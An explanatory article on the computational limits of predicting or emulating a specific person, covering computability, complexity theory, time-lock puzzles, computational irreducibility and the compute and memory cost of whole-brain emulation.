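# Computational limits on simulating or predicting a specific person

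## What would count as simulating or predicting one person?

Computational limits on simulating or predicting a specific person are the limits that time, memory and information place on using a computer to work out what that person will do. The subject spans computer science, neuroscience, physics and psychology. A brain is a physical object, and no known law of physics prevents a computer from reproducing what it does. That leaves open whether anyone could pay for the computation, supply the right data and get the answer before the person acts.

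The question comes up in fields that otherwise have little contact. Decision theorists reason about a predictor who knows in advance what someone will choose. Neuroscientists have discussed running a particular brain as software. Researchers now give language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) a real person's records and ask for the answers that person would give. Some arguments about advanced AI assume that a capable enough system could simulate a human being, while others assume that no system could. People in these fields often use "simulate" and "predict" for quite different tasks, so the terms need to be defined first.

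### Prediction, simulation and emulation

A prediction is a statement, made in advance, of what a person will do or how likely each of their options is. It can be made by any method. A woman who says her brother will order the fish has made a prediction, and so has an insurer who reads a probability off an actuarial table.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation in the same way as *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). A simulation is a computation that produces the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation is a computation that produces those outputs by running the target's own internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. That level is the size of the smallest parts the model represents, which could be brain regions, neurons,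 ion channels or atoms. A claim to have emulated a brain is incomplete unless it specifies the level, because a model that is faithful neuron by neuron may still only simulate what happens inside each neuron.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. It does well on material that resembles the diary, but they expect it to fail in new situations because training did not capture the causes that produced the text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, the model would most likely generate a plausible but invented answer, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory trace or report that there was none. A diary contains very little information about something as complicated as a brain,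 and a great many different brain states could have produced the same pages.

This thought experiment supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. The diary does not determine the state of the writer's brain, but it might still determine the writer's next choice, since people whose brains differ in countless ways may all order the fish.

Calling a model an "emulation" also does not guarantee that it is accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues set out minimum conditions for calling a model a brain emulation, including conditions on its wiring, cell types, ability to change with experience and resolution in time. They treat faithfulness, meaning how closely the model's predictions match the biological original, as a separate quantity to measure afterwards. A crude emulation could easily forecast worse than a good simulation. Even a perfect emulation could predict what a person will do only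 if it had the inputs that the person was going to receive (the weather, a phone call, a colleague's bad mood) and finished running before the person acted.

### How much of the person has to come out right

Zanichelli and colleagues grade the behaviour of brain models along several dimensions, among them whether a model copes with situations unlike its data and whether it learns as the original would over seconds, days or years. For forecasting one individual, a single scale of targets is handier:

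- the next choice between two options, such as signing a contract or refusing;
- a probability for each option;
- a typical day, meaning a run of behaviour that an acquaintance could not tell from a real day of that person's;
- the exact course of a life, with every act in order and on its date.

Suppose a woman drinks tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on the rest, in no pattern that anyone can find. A forecaster who says "tea" every day is right 80% of the time but never predicts coffee. Another forecaster, who gives tea an 80% chance every day, has the probability exactly right but still cannot say what she will drink on Tuesday. Testing the second forecast takes a long run of mornings, because a single coffee cannot refute an 80% chance of tea.

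A simulation that gets her typical day right has to include coffee one morning in five, but it has no way to place the coffees on the correct mornings. It will therefore match her actual choice on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of mornings, which is worse than the 80% that the forecaster gets by predicting tea every day. A model's accuracy about what someone tends to do is thus weak evidence of its accuracy about what they will do on a particular day, and vice versa.

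The last target is much harder than the rest. If a predictor gets each choice right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of getting a hundred choices in a row right, and about one chance in 23,000 of getting a thousand. Lenders, doctors and negotiators usually need to predict only the next choice, or the odds of it.

### Possible, computable, tractable, available

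"A computer could predict her" can mean at least four things: that the process is physically possible, that it is computable, that it is tractable, or that somebody has the data and machines to do it. Each claim in this list can be true even if the next one is false.

Physical possibility is the easiest of these to establish. The woman's behaviour is a physical process, and no known physics rules out a second system going through a matching process.

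A question is computable if some fixed procedure answers it in a finite number of steps, however many that takes. The standard model of such a procedure is the Turing machine, which Duwell, in *Physics and Computation*, describes as a mathematical construct and not an actual device. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table that determines the next move from the current state and symbol. Alan Turing designed it in 1936 to represent a person calculating by rule with pencil and paper. Under the original Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can work out anything that such a person can work out by a mechanical method. Duwell stresses that this implies little about what other physical systems can do.

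The physical Church–Turing thesis is the further claim that no physical system exceeds the computing power of a Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* divides it into a bold and a modest version. The bold version is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process. The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a usable physical device can compute. To be usable, a device must, among other conditions, have inputs and outputs that people can read, and people must be able to set it to a chosen starting point and repeat the run.

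The modest version is better supported than the bold one. Every computing machine built so far conforms to it, and designs for exceptions have so far required things like infinite precision or unusual regions of spacetime. But a person is not that kind of device, because nobody can return her to her state last Monday and run her again. The modest version therefore applies to the machine making the prediction but not to the person being predicted. Guaranteeing that a program exists that could simulate her requires something closer to the bold version, which faces difficulties.

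Part of the difficulty is chance. If atoms decay at random, then a record of the decays in an endlessly renewed radioactive sample is, with probability one, a sequence that no Turing machine generates, because there are uncountably many infinite sequences and only countably many machines. If similar randomness affects what people do, a program might still give the right odds for each act, but it could match the acts themselves only by luck. The argument about Turing machines requires an infinite sequence, however, whereas a person makes finitely many choices, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. Everything a person will ever do is therefore computable in a trivial sense, but the programmer would need the list to write the program.

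The other part is approximation. Computer models of the weather do not reproduce the atmosphere exactly, and a model of a person would not reproduce her exactly either. According to the encyclopedia, once the bold thesis becomes a claim about approximating a process as closely as one likes, its truth varies from case to case, depending on the dynamics of the system, how much people know about it, and how much time and memory they have available.

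Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, states the thesis precisely: it holds for a universe, or a portion of one, if a computable function takes a starting state and a length of time and returns the state at the end of that time. Wolpert notes that whether our own universe meets this condition is still disputed. The paper also defines simulation for universes that evolve deterministically. One universe can simulate another if, for every starting state of the second and every interval Δt, the first universe's computer can be set up so that, from some time τ onwards, it holds the second universe's state at Δt. This definition is stricter than the one Zanichelli and colleagues use, because it requires the whole state and not only outward behaviour. But it sets no limit on τ, so a computer qualifies even if it takes far longer than Δt to work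 out the state.

### What "tractable" means

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time and memory, grow with the size of the problem. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers have focused too much on whether problems are computable and too little on the resources needed to solve them. Differences in these resources can be large enough to amount to differences in kind. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book.

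The most important distinction is between polynomial growth, where the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of n, and exponential growth, where n is in the exponent. Suppose a forecast depends on 100 yes-or-no facts about a person that the forecaster doesn't know. A method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, which a machine performing a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A method that tries every combination of answers needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, which would take the same machine some 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. On a machine a thousand times faster, the first method could handle about 32 times as many facts in the same time, but the second could handle only about ten more facts.

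P is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which some method can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard, as with a large Sudoku. Nobody has proved that NP contains any problem outside P, but Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that it does.

Theorists usually equate "tractable" with "solvable in polynomial time". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls this the Cobham–Edmonds thesis and lists objections to it. A method that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps is polynomial but useless, while some exponential methods have running times that grow so slowly that they would be quick on any input of realistic size. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* replies that such cases are rare among the problems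 people have studied. Polynomial methods mostly turn out, after some work, to have modest constants and exponents.

Complexity theory describes how the time or memory needed to solve an infinite family of problems grows with the problem size, n. A specific person is a single case of fixed size, so a theorem about growth rates does not apply to that person until someone specifies the family and what n counts. For example, n could be the number of neurons in the person's brain, the number of hours until the event being predicted, or the number of people they will deal with before then. Without these details, the claim that predicting a person is "exponentially hard" cannot be checked.

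The difficulty of prediction also depends on which inputs count. Worst-case complexity, the usual measure, is the largest number of steps that a method needs on any input of size n. Average-case complexity is the expected number of steps when inputs occur with given probabilities. The two can differ greatly. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. No known method is fast on every formula, but some methods quickly solve large classes of the formulas that arise in practice. Similarly, a proof that predicting people is hard in the worst case might rely on contrived situations that no one ever meets, and predicting what someone does on an ordinary day could still be easy.

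That does not entitle a forecaster to assume that the average case is easy. According to the encyclopedia's notes, worst-case complexity is often the more reliable guide unless one can make fairly specific assumptions about which inputs are likely. For a person, that means specifying which situations she will meet and how often, and this is itself a forecast. (A worst-case assumption, the deliberate premise that an opponent or a situation is as bad as it could be, is a different thing and belongs to the design of arguments, not to the measurement of running time.)

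The last requirement is enough data and hardware, and a shortage of either can prevent a computation that is easy in principle. A computer can easily multiply two 100-digit numbers, but only if it has both. Emulating a person requires the starting state of that person's brain at the chosen level of detail, which a diary does not supply. It also requires hardware that can run the model faster than real time, and the computing power needed depends heavily on the level of detail. Unlike computability, the availability of data and hardware depends on the laboratory and the year, so one laboratory might have enough in twenty years even if none does now.

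The answer also depends on what is being predicted. The woman at the restaurant has for years had everything she needs to predict that her brother will order the fish, but she has neither the data nor the computer to predict the exact course of his life.

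## Can a person be predicted with less computing than their brain uses?

A forecaster who copies every step of a person's thinking does at least as much computing as the person's brain does. Some forecasts need far less. Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that astronomers can approximate a gas planet's orbit well with Kepler's laws, without considering its molecules. People could likewise be predicted with less computing than their brains use if the process behind their choices had a shortcut, meaning a method that reaches the same answer in fewer steps.

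### The time hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers with more time can answer questions that computers with substantially less time cannot. This is the time hierarchy theorem. Rao (2024), in *Lecture 5*, states it for two limits on running time, r(n) and t(n), where n is the length of the input. If r(n) × log r(n) grows more slowly than t(n), then there is a yes-or-no question that some Turing machine answers within time t(n), up to a constant factor, and that no Turing machine answers within time r(n). For example, some questions take n³ steps and have no n² method. (Both limits must be ones that a machine can work out in the time they allow, which is true of almost any limit that people use.)

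The logarithm comes from the extra steps needed to run one program inside another. A universal machine runs any program from its description. If the program takes T steps, the universal machine takes about C × T log T steps, where C depends on the program but not on its input.

The proof constructs a function f that no fast method can compute. The input to f is the description of a program. A universal machine runs the program for t(n) steps, with that description as the program's input. The value of f is 1 if the program halts in that time with the output 0, and 0 otherwise. This simulation computes f in roughly t(n) steps.

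Now suppose that a faster program, B, computed f in roughly r(n) steps. Redundant lines can be added to B's description without changing what B does, and with enough of them, t(n) exceeds the number of steps needed to simulate B on that description. The simulation then finishes within the limit, so the value of f for this input is the opposite of B's output. B therefore gets f wrong, so no such program can exist.

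*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd 2013) applies the argument to decisions. Lloyd's "decider" is a program that receives a problem and answers yes or no. If it has not answered after T steps, that counts as a no, just as a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point has to fight. Lloyd concludes that any general method for predicting deciders' answers must sometimes take more than T steps. He thinks this explains why people feel free, since they cannot in general learn what they will decide without going through the deliberation or something equally long.

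Lloyd also writes that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much effort as making them, but the proof supports only "sometimes". It is a worst-case result, built on programs that run on their own descriptions. Lloyd himself gives a counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, and she always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos, even though he first studied the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible.

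### Shortcuts for one program, and faster machines

The theorem rules out a single method that takes any program and any input and always gets the answer substantially sooner than the program does. A particular program may still have a shortcut. Krumm and Müller describe a machine that reads an input of ℓ binary digits, computes the 2^ℓ-th prime number on its internal tape, and then halts without printing anything. Given a 20-digit input, it computes the 1,048,576th prime. Anyone who knows the machine's design can immediately predict that it will output nothing. Similarly, Lloyd's long deliberations at Josie's made no difference to the result.

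If a person's brain is a program at all, it is also one particular program, so the theorem doesn't settle whether it has shortcuts or help anyone find them. Lloyd's wife found shortcuts for predicting him by eating many lunches with him.

Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that even if there is no shortcut, the theorem would not prevent one person, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, because Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob has. For example, some program can simulate every n²-step program in about n^2.0001 steps, so the theorem rules out only simulations that are significantly faster than the original.

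The exponent 2.0001 describes what happens as n grows without limit. With the simulation method in Rao's notes, n^2.0001 steps are enough only once n has more than 50,000 digits. For a program of 10¹⁵ steps, the logarithm in that method is about 50, so the general-purpose simulator needs about 50C times as many steps as the program, not just a fraction of a percent more.

Alice can avoid most of this overhead, which comes from having to interpret arbitrary programs. If she has a copy of Bob's program and a computer of the same design that runs twice as fast, she performs the same steps as Bob and finishes in half the time. The theorem is about how many steps a prediction needs, so it does not rule out predicting Bob by running those steps faster. Aaronson therefore sets computational obstacles aside and looks for limits in quantum physics, which might stop Alice from learning Bob's exact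 state.

In his reply, he assumes that Alice already has Bob's program and starting state, and that faster machines are available. The theorem doesn't cover how she would get the program, which is likely to be the hard part if Bob is a human being.

### What more processors can and cannot speed up

Alice can speed up her computer by using faster components or more of them. More components help only if parts of the work can be done at the same time. To add up 1,048,576 numbers, a single adder needs about a million additions in a row. About half a million adders can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. In other calculations, each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra adders wouldn't help.

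Complexity theorists study this difference with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute an AND, an OR or a NOT. The circuit evaluation problem is to find a circuit's output, given the circuit and its inputs. A single processor can easily do this by evaluating the gates in order, so the problem is in P. It is also P-complete, which means every other problem in P can be converted into it by a method that runs quickly on parallel machines.

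The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For a circuit of a million gates, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400, so a method with that growth rate would need a few hundred rounds where a single processor needs a million steps. If anyone found an NC method for evaluating every circuit, every problem in P would also be in NC. Most theorists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

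A brain does many things at once, so parallel hardware can take on much of its work. The steps it must do in sequence are also slow. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so a chain in which each neuron waits for the one before it can complete at most about a thousand steps per second. Electronic components switch in about a nanosecond. If Alice has enough hardware to match everything the brain does simultaneously, sequential steps are therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck in forecasting the next few seconds.

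Long forecasts are different because a year of such a chain has about 30 billion links. Alice cannot save time by simulating Monday on one computer and Tuesday on another, because Tuesday's simulation has to start from the state in which Monday's ends. The P-completeness of circuit evaluation suggests that no general method avoids this kind of waiting. Like the hierarchy theorem, this is a general result, and particular circuits can be exceptions. For example, if a million NOT gates are connected in a row, the output equals the input because a million is even, so there is no need to evaluate the gates one by one.

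### Tying a choice to a time-lock puzzle

A person can deliberately make a choice depend on a long chain of steps. Cryptographers use such chains in time-lock puzzles, which are meant to hide an answer until someone has spent a certain amount of time computing it. The usual method is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, and repeat.

Suppose we start with 2 and square repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The third squaring, for example, gives 256, which leaves 25. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Ten people working together would finish no sooner than one, because each squaring starts from the previous result.

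Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the chain of squarings. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. When the modulus is the product of two different odd primes, p and q, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (p − 1) × (q − 1) powers. Here that is 6 × 10 = 60. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

With numbers this small, a solver might also notice that the results cycle. Serious puzzles use a modulus hundreds of digits long, so nobody expects to see the results repeat, and nobody can find the factors in a reasonable time on present computers. A machine that does a million squarings a second would need a full day to solve a puzzle that requires 86.4 billion of them. For someone who knows the factors of a 600-digit modulus, about 37 squarings reduce the exponent and about 2,000 more give the answer, which takes around two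 thousandths of a second on the same machine. Cryptographers rely on there being no method that avoids both the factors and the squarings. Nobody has found one, but nobody has proved that none exists.

Suppose a woman decides to sign a contract if the answer to her puzzle is even and to refuse if it is odd. The small puzzle's answer is even, so she signs. With the day-long puzzle, a forecaster who does not know the factors must either do the squarings or guess, with about a 50% chance of being right. A quick method that predicted her choice correctly for whichever puzzle she picked would also quickly determine whether the answers to such puzzles are odd or even, and nobody without the factors has such a method.

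The protection has limits. A forecaster whose machine squares twice as fast would have the answer by midday, and whoever made the puzzle may have known it from the start. The forecaster may also doubt that she will stick to her resolution. And her laptop does the hard computation, since people can't square 600-digit numbers in their heads. If the puzzle has no other shortcut, the example shows that no quick general method can predict everything a person with a laptop might do, but it is not evidence that what she eats for breakfast is hard to predict.

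### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram thinks that unavoidable chains of steps are common in nature. In *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?* (2009), he describes a process as computationally irreducible if no other system can "outrun" it, so that in effect the only way to learn the outcome is to follow the process itself. According to Krumm and Müller, he strongly suspects that the overall behaviour of the human brain is computationally irreducible.

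His main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some rules soon make every cell the same colour or settle into a repeating pattern, so the result after any number of steps is easy to predict. Others keep producing complicated patterns.

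Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* that if a pattern is repetitive or nested, the effort of finding its outcome after t steps is typically proportional to the number of digits in t, which is seven when t is a million. If the process is irreducible, a forecaster may have to go through all million steps.

A process can look complicated and still have a shortcut for predicting it. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours was black, and from a random starting row the pattern looks random. But a cell's colour after 1,024 steps depends on only two cells of the starting row. It is black if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black. Rule 110 is a more convincing example of a process without a shortcut. Matthew Cook showed that, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

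Wolfram conjectures that every process that does not become constant or repetitive has this same universal power. If so, no forecaster is computationally more sophisticated than the process it forecasts, and Wolfram thinks it would have to be to find a shortcut. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) notes that researchers have demonstrated universality for only a very limited number of cellular automata, and that extending the conjecture to natural processes is also open to objection. He then grants both the conjecture and its extension, and argues that unpredictability still does not follow, whichever precise meaning one gives to "irreducible".

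One possible meaning comes from the halting problem. No single algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that many algorithms could each give correct answers for a broad range of cases. A scientist who wants to predict one kind of process doesn't need an algorithm that predicts every kind.

Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a stricter definition based on running time. Roughly, a process is irreducible if every efficient way of computing its n-th state has to pass through approximations of all the earlier states. Definitions like this compare how running times grow as n goes to infinity, so a method whose running time grows faster can still be quicker at every n that matters in practice. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of counting bacteria that divide once per generation. Adding them one at a time takes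 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, while doubling the total takes n steps. But if the doubling method includes enough superfluous operations in each generation, it is slower than adding one at a time until about the tenth generation.

Accepting a less precise prediction is another way around irreducibility. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld merged neighbouring cells of cellular automata into larger blocks and found that some apparently irreducible rules then followed simpler rules that are easy to predict. Tabatabaei Ghomi takes this to show that irreducibility holds only at full resolution. But this may not help forecasters much. In one of his examples, rule 110 becomes rule 0, under which every cell is always white, so predicting white is correct but useless. A less detailed description of a process is easier to predict, but it may leave out the detail the forecaster wanted.

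He argues more broadly that prediction comes in degrees, and illustrates this with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. For each possible outcome, the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, is squared. These squares are added up for each forecast, and the score is the average of the sums over all forecasts. With two possible outcomes, a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. For the woman who drinks tea on 80% of mornings, a forecaster who is certain of tea every day scores 0.40, and one who gives tea an 80% chance every day scores 0.32. Both do better, without simulating any neurons, than a forecaster who gives tea a 50% chance every day and scores 0.50.

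A program that uses very little computing can predict some human choices better than chance. Aaronson wrote a few lines of code that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked and tried to guess each key before they pressed it. The program only looked at which key had tended to follow the most recent few presses, and it was regularly right about 70% of the time. He compares this with an experiment by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues, who used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press, and were right about 60% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and Soon's team spaced out their trials so that earlier presses wouldn't help predict later ones.

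Tabatabaei Ghomi shows that "irreducible" does not imply "unpredictable", but not that people are predictable. If the brain's activity is irreducible, predicting the exact course of someone's life may well require working through all of it step by step, but estimating the odds that they will drink tea tomorrow need not.

Krumm and Müller ask a related question about what a successful computation must contain, however long it takes. They imagine a cook, John Smith, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, someone scans his apartment and locks the data in a safe with a computer, which works out what he will make but may not finish until after he has eaten. They ask whether something in the safe must correspond to his thoughts of his wife.

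They conjecture that for most programs, a universal machine that reproduces the program's outputs typically does so by some form of step-by-step simulation. If so, a simulation of a brain that was right in every case would usually have to be an emulation. The conjecture is unproven, and the obvious way of stating it is false, because someone can build a universal machine that recognises the silent prime-computing program and halts at once without simulating it. Even a true version would apply only to exact reproduction of everything John might do. A neighbour can still guess "omelette" because it is John's wife's birthday, without modelling his thoughts.

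### Computers that have to simulate themselves

Alice's computer is in the same world as Bob and can affect him. If it stands in the next room, it warms the air and Bob may hear its fan, so a complete simulation of his surroundings has to include the computer running it. That computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. Wolpert proves that this is possible under certain assumptions, but that the result always comes too late to be a prediction.

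One assumption is the physical Church–Turing thesis, applied to a universe, or an isolated part of one, that evolves in discrete steps. The other, which he calls the reverse thesis, is that the universe contains a computer that can run any Turing machine's program, with memory that can grow as needed. A universe where the reverse thesis holds can simulate another where the physical thesis holds.

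A more surprising result applies when both theses hold in the same universe, with the reverse thesis in a slightly stricter form. For any interval Δt, there is then a program that makes the computer eventually output the state of the whole universe at Δt, including the computer's own state. This avoids the endless regress because a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene lets a program use its own description.

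The delay follows from counting bits. If the computer finished by time Δt, its memory at Δt would hold an encoding of the entire universe at Δt. That universe consists of the memory's own contents plus at least one bit about everything else. With the kind of encoding Wolpert assumes, the memory's contents would have to be longer than themselves. The computer must therefore finish after Δt, so its output describes the past.

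Simulation in Wolpert's sense does not require predicting anything in advance. He points out that a computer could satisfy the definition by doing nothing until Δt and then copying down the state of its surroundings. He suggests ruling this out by requiring that the computer be cut off from its environment early on, but it could still count the steps up to Δt and only then start calculating.

The limit applies only to a computer that outputs the complete state of a world that includes the computer itself. To predict Bob, Alice can leave her computer out of the model, or represent it as a simple source of heat and noise, and accept whatever small error results. Wolpert's proof does not imply any such delay for a machine that simulates only Bob and his room.

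### Running a model forward and searching for an input

So far Alice has only wanted to know what Bob will do in a given situation. To predict this, she runs a model of him forward, and the computation required is proportional to the period she simulates, so an hour takes sixty times as much as a minute. If she instead wants to get Bob to do something, she has to find the letter, offer or argument that would produce the response she wants.

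Wolfram suspects that the gap between these two tasks is almost exponential in nearly every system whose behaviour looks complex. That is a guess about nature, but the contrast is well understood for circuits. Evaluating a circuit on a given input takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any input makes it output 1 is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for the second problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, which nearly all theorists assume is impossible.

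Suppose Alice has a perfect model of Bob and is writing him a letter that involves 30 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to mention the price or to apologise first. That gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible letters. If each run of the model takes a minute, trying them all one after another takes about 2,000 years. The runs are independent, so a billion copies of the model working in parallel could get through nearly all the letters in one minute. But adding 30 more decisions would multiply the number of runs by about another billion.

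These estimates assume that Alice tries every letter, but she seldom has to. If one letter in a thousand would persuade Bob, she can pick letters at random and expect to find one that works after about a thousand runs. She may also accept a letter that works fairly well. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that people routinely find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, for instance when they seat wedding guests so that friends share a table and enemies do not. He also cites an experiment in which an amoeba found approximate solutions to one such problem in a time that grew only in proportion to the problem's size.

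For a real person, the difficulty of the search therefore depends on how rare the successful inputs are and whether near misses hint at where to look next. Fitting the model to Bob's past behaviour is also a search, through the model's possible settings. Simple prediction doesn't require searching for an input. If the letter is already in the post and Alice only wants to know how Bob will answer it, she needs to run the model only once.

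## What would it take to emulate one particular brain?

To run a model of Bob even once, Alice needs the model and a computer fast enough to finish before he acts. If the model emulates his brain, both requirements depend on how detailed it is. A less detailed model needs less computing and less data about Bob, but it may leave out something that affects what he does.

### The cost of the neurons

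A neuron receives electrical pulses, called spikes, from other neurons through junctions called synapses. Each incoming spike raises or lowers the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and when the voltage gets high enough, the neuron sends out its own spike.

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that behaves this way. It treats the cell as a point without any shape and keeps track of one number, the voltage u. At each time step the computer moves u a little way back towards its resting value (the leak), adds the effect of any input, and checks whether u has passed a threshold. If it has, the model neuron spikes and u drops back to a fixed value. Between spikes, u follows the equation

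τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R × I

where I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one neuron with this model takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time, or 4,000 to 40,000 per second. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so simulating the neurons alone would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per simulated second.

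Neurons spike because sodium and potassium flow through channels in the membrane, which open and close at rates that depend on the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described this process in 1952, using measurements from a squid's giant nerve fibre. Their model tracks at least four linked quantities and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, so that one branch of the cell can respond to its inputs before any signal reaches the cell body.

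| Model of each neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4,000 to 40,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | about 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | about 6 million | about 5 × 10¹⁷ |

A computer working at these rates would only keep pace with the brain, so Alice would need a faster one to make a forecast.

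### Synapses and memory

The synapses probably require more computation than the neurons. Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and a conventional simulation updates each of them every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. Even the low estimate, with one operation per update, requires 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 300 times the upper figure for integrate-and-fire neurons. Ten operations per update would make it 10¹⁹, which matches the estimate for a human brain on the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

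Machines of about that size exist. The supercomputer El Capitan can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that xAI's Colossus cluster, which has 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), could in theory exceed 10²⁰ with low-precision arithmetic.

A program could also skip most of the updates. Recordings from human cortex often show average rates of only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, so a typical synapse receives no spike during most of the 10,000 updates. Event-driven programs compute a synapse's effect only when a spike arrives, which could reduce the total by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller when many neurons are firing, because keeping track of the events takes more computation. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are also hard to simulate this way because their state changes continuously.

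Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. Storing one four-byte number for each of 100 trillion synapses takes 400 terabytes, and most synapse models need several numbers. The website's estimate for a human brain is 1 to 3 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a recent GPU, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model's current state would take about 3,500 to 10,400 of them.

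These processors would also have to exchange spikes constantly, and the links between chips have improved much more slowly than the chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while link speed has grown by a factor of 1.4 and memory speed by 1.6.

All of these estimates are rough. For a mouse brain, the full report gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second in one place, while the accompanying website gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵, which is 50 to 100 times as much.

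### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biology the model has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues give a narrower range because they chose two levels of detail and estimated the computing power each would need. They still call the true requirement "radically uncertain", since nobody knows which level of detail is sufficient. Their more detailed version has five compartments per neuron, and they note that highly detailed models could need hundreds. Both versions omit the slow chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond and cannot form new memories.

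Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives a low-end figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%. But a computer can perform tasks as well as a person without emulating that person. It can play chess as well as Bob while choosing different moves, so Carlsmith's estimate doesn't show that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to predict Bob.

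Simulating every atom in even one neuron is infeasible. Molecular dynamics programs calculate the forces on each atom and then move it slightly, in time steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). According to Zanichelli and colleagues, typical runs cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and the longest reach a few microseconds, while an ion channel may take milliseconds or even seconds to open or close.

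A 1.4-kilogram brain contains roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ per neuron if divided equally. Simulating one neuron for one second with molecular dynamics would therefore mean moving atoms about 1.6 × 10³⁰ times. Even if each move took a single operation, El Capitan would need around 29,000 years. Zanichelli and colleagues expect molecular dynamics to help only indirectly, by supplying measurements of ion channels for coarser models.

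It is still an open question which level of detail, between atoms and point neurons, is enough to emulate a brain. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London approached this question by testing how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They took a detailed computer model of a large cell from layer 5 of the cortex and trained networks to reproduce its output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the model cell's NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage, one hidden layer was enough.

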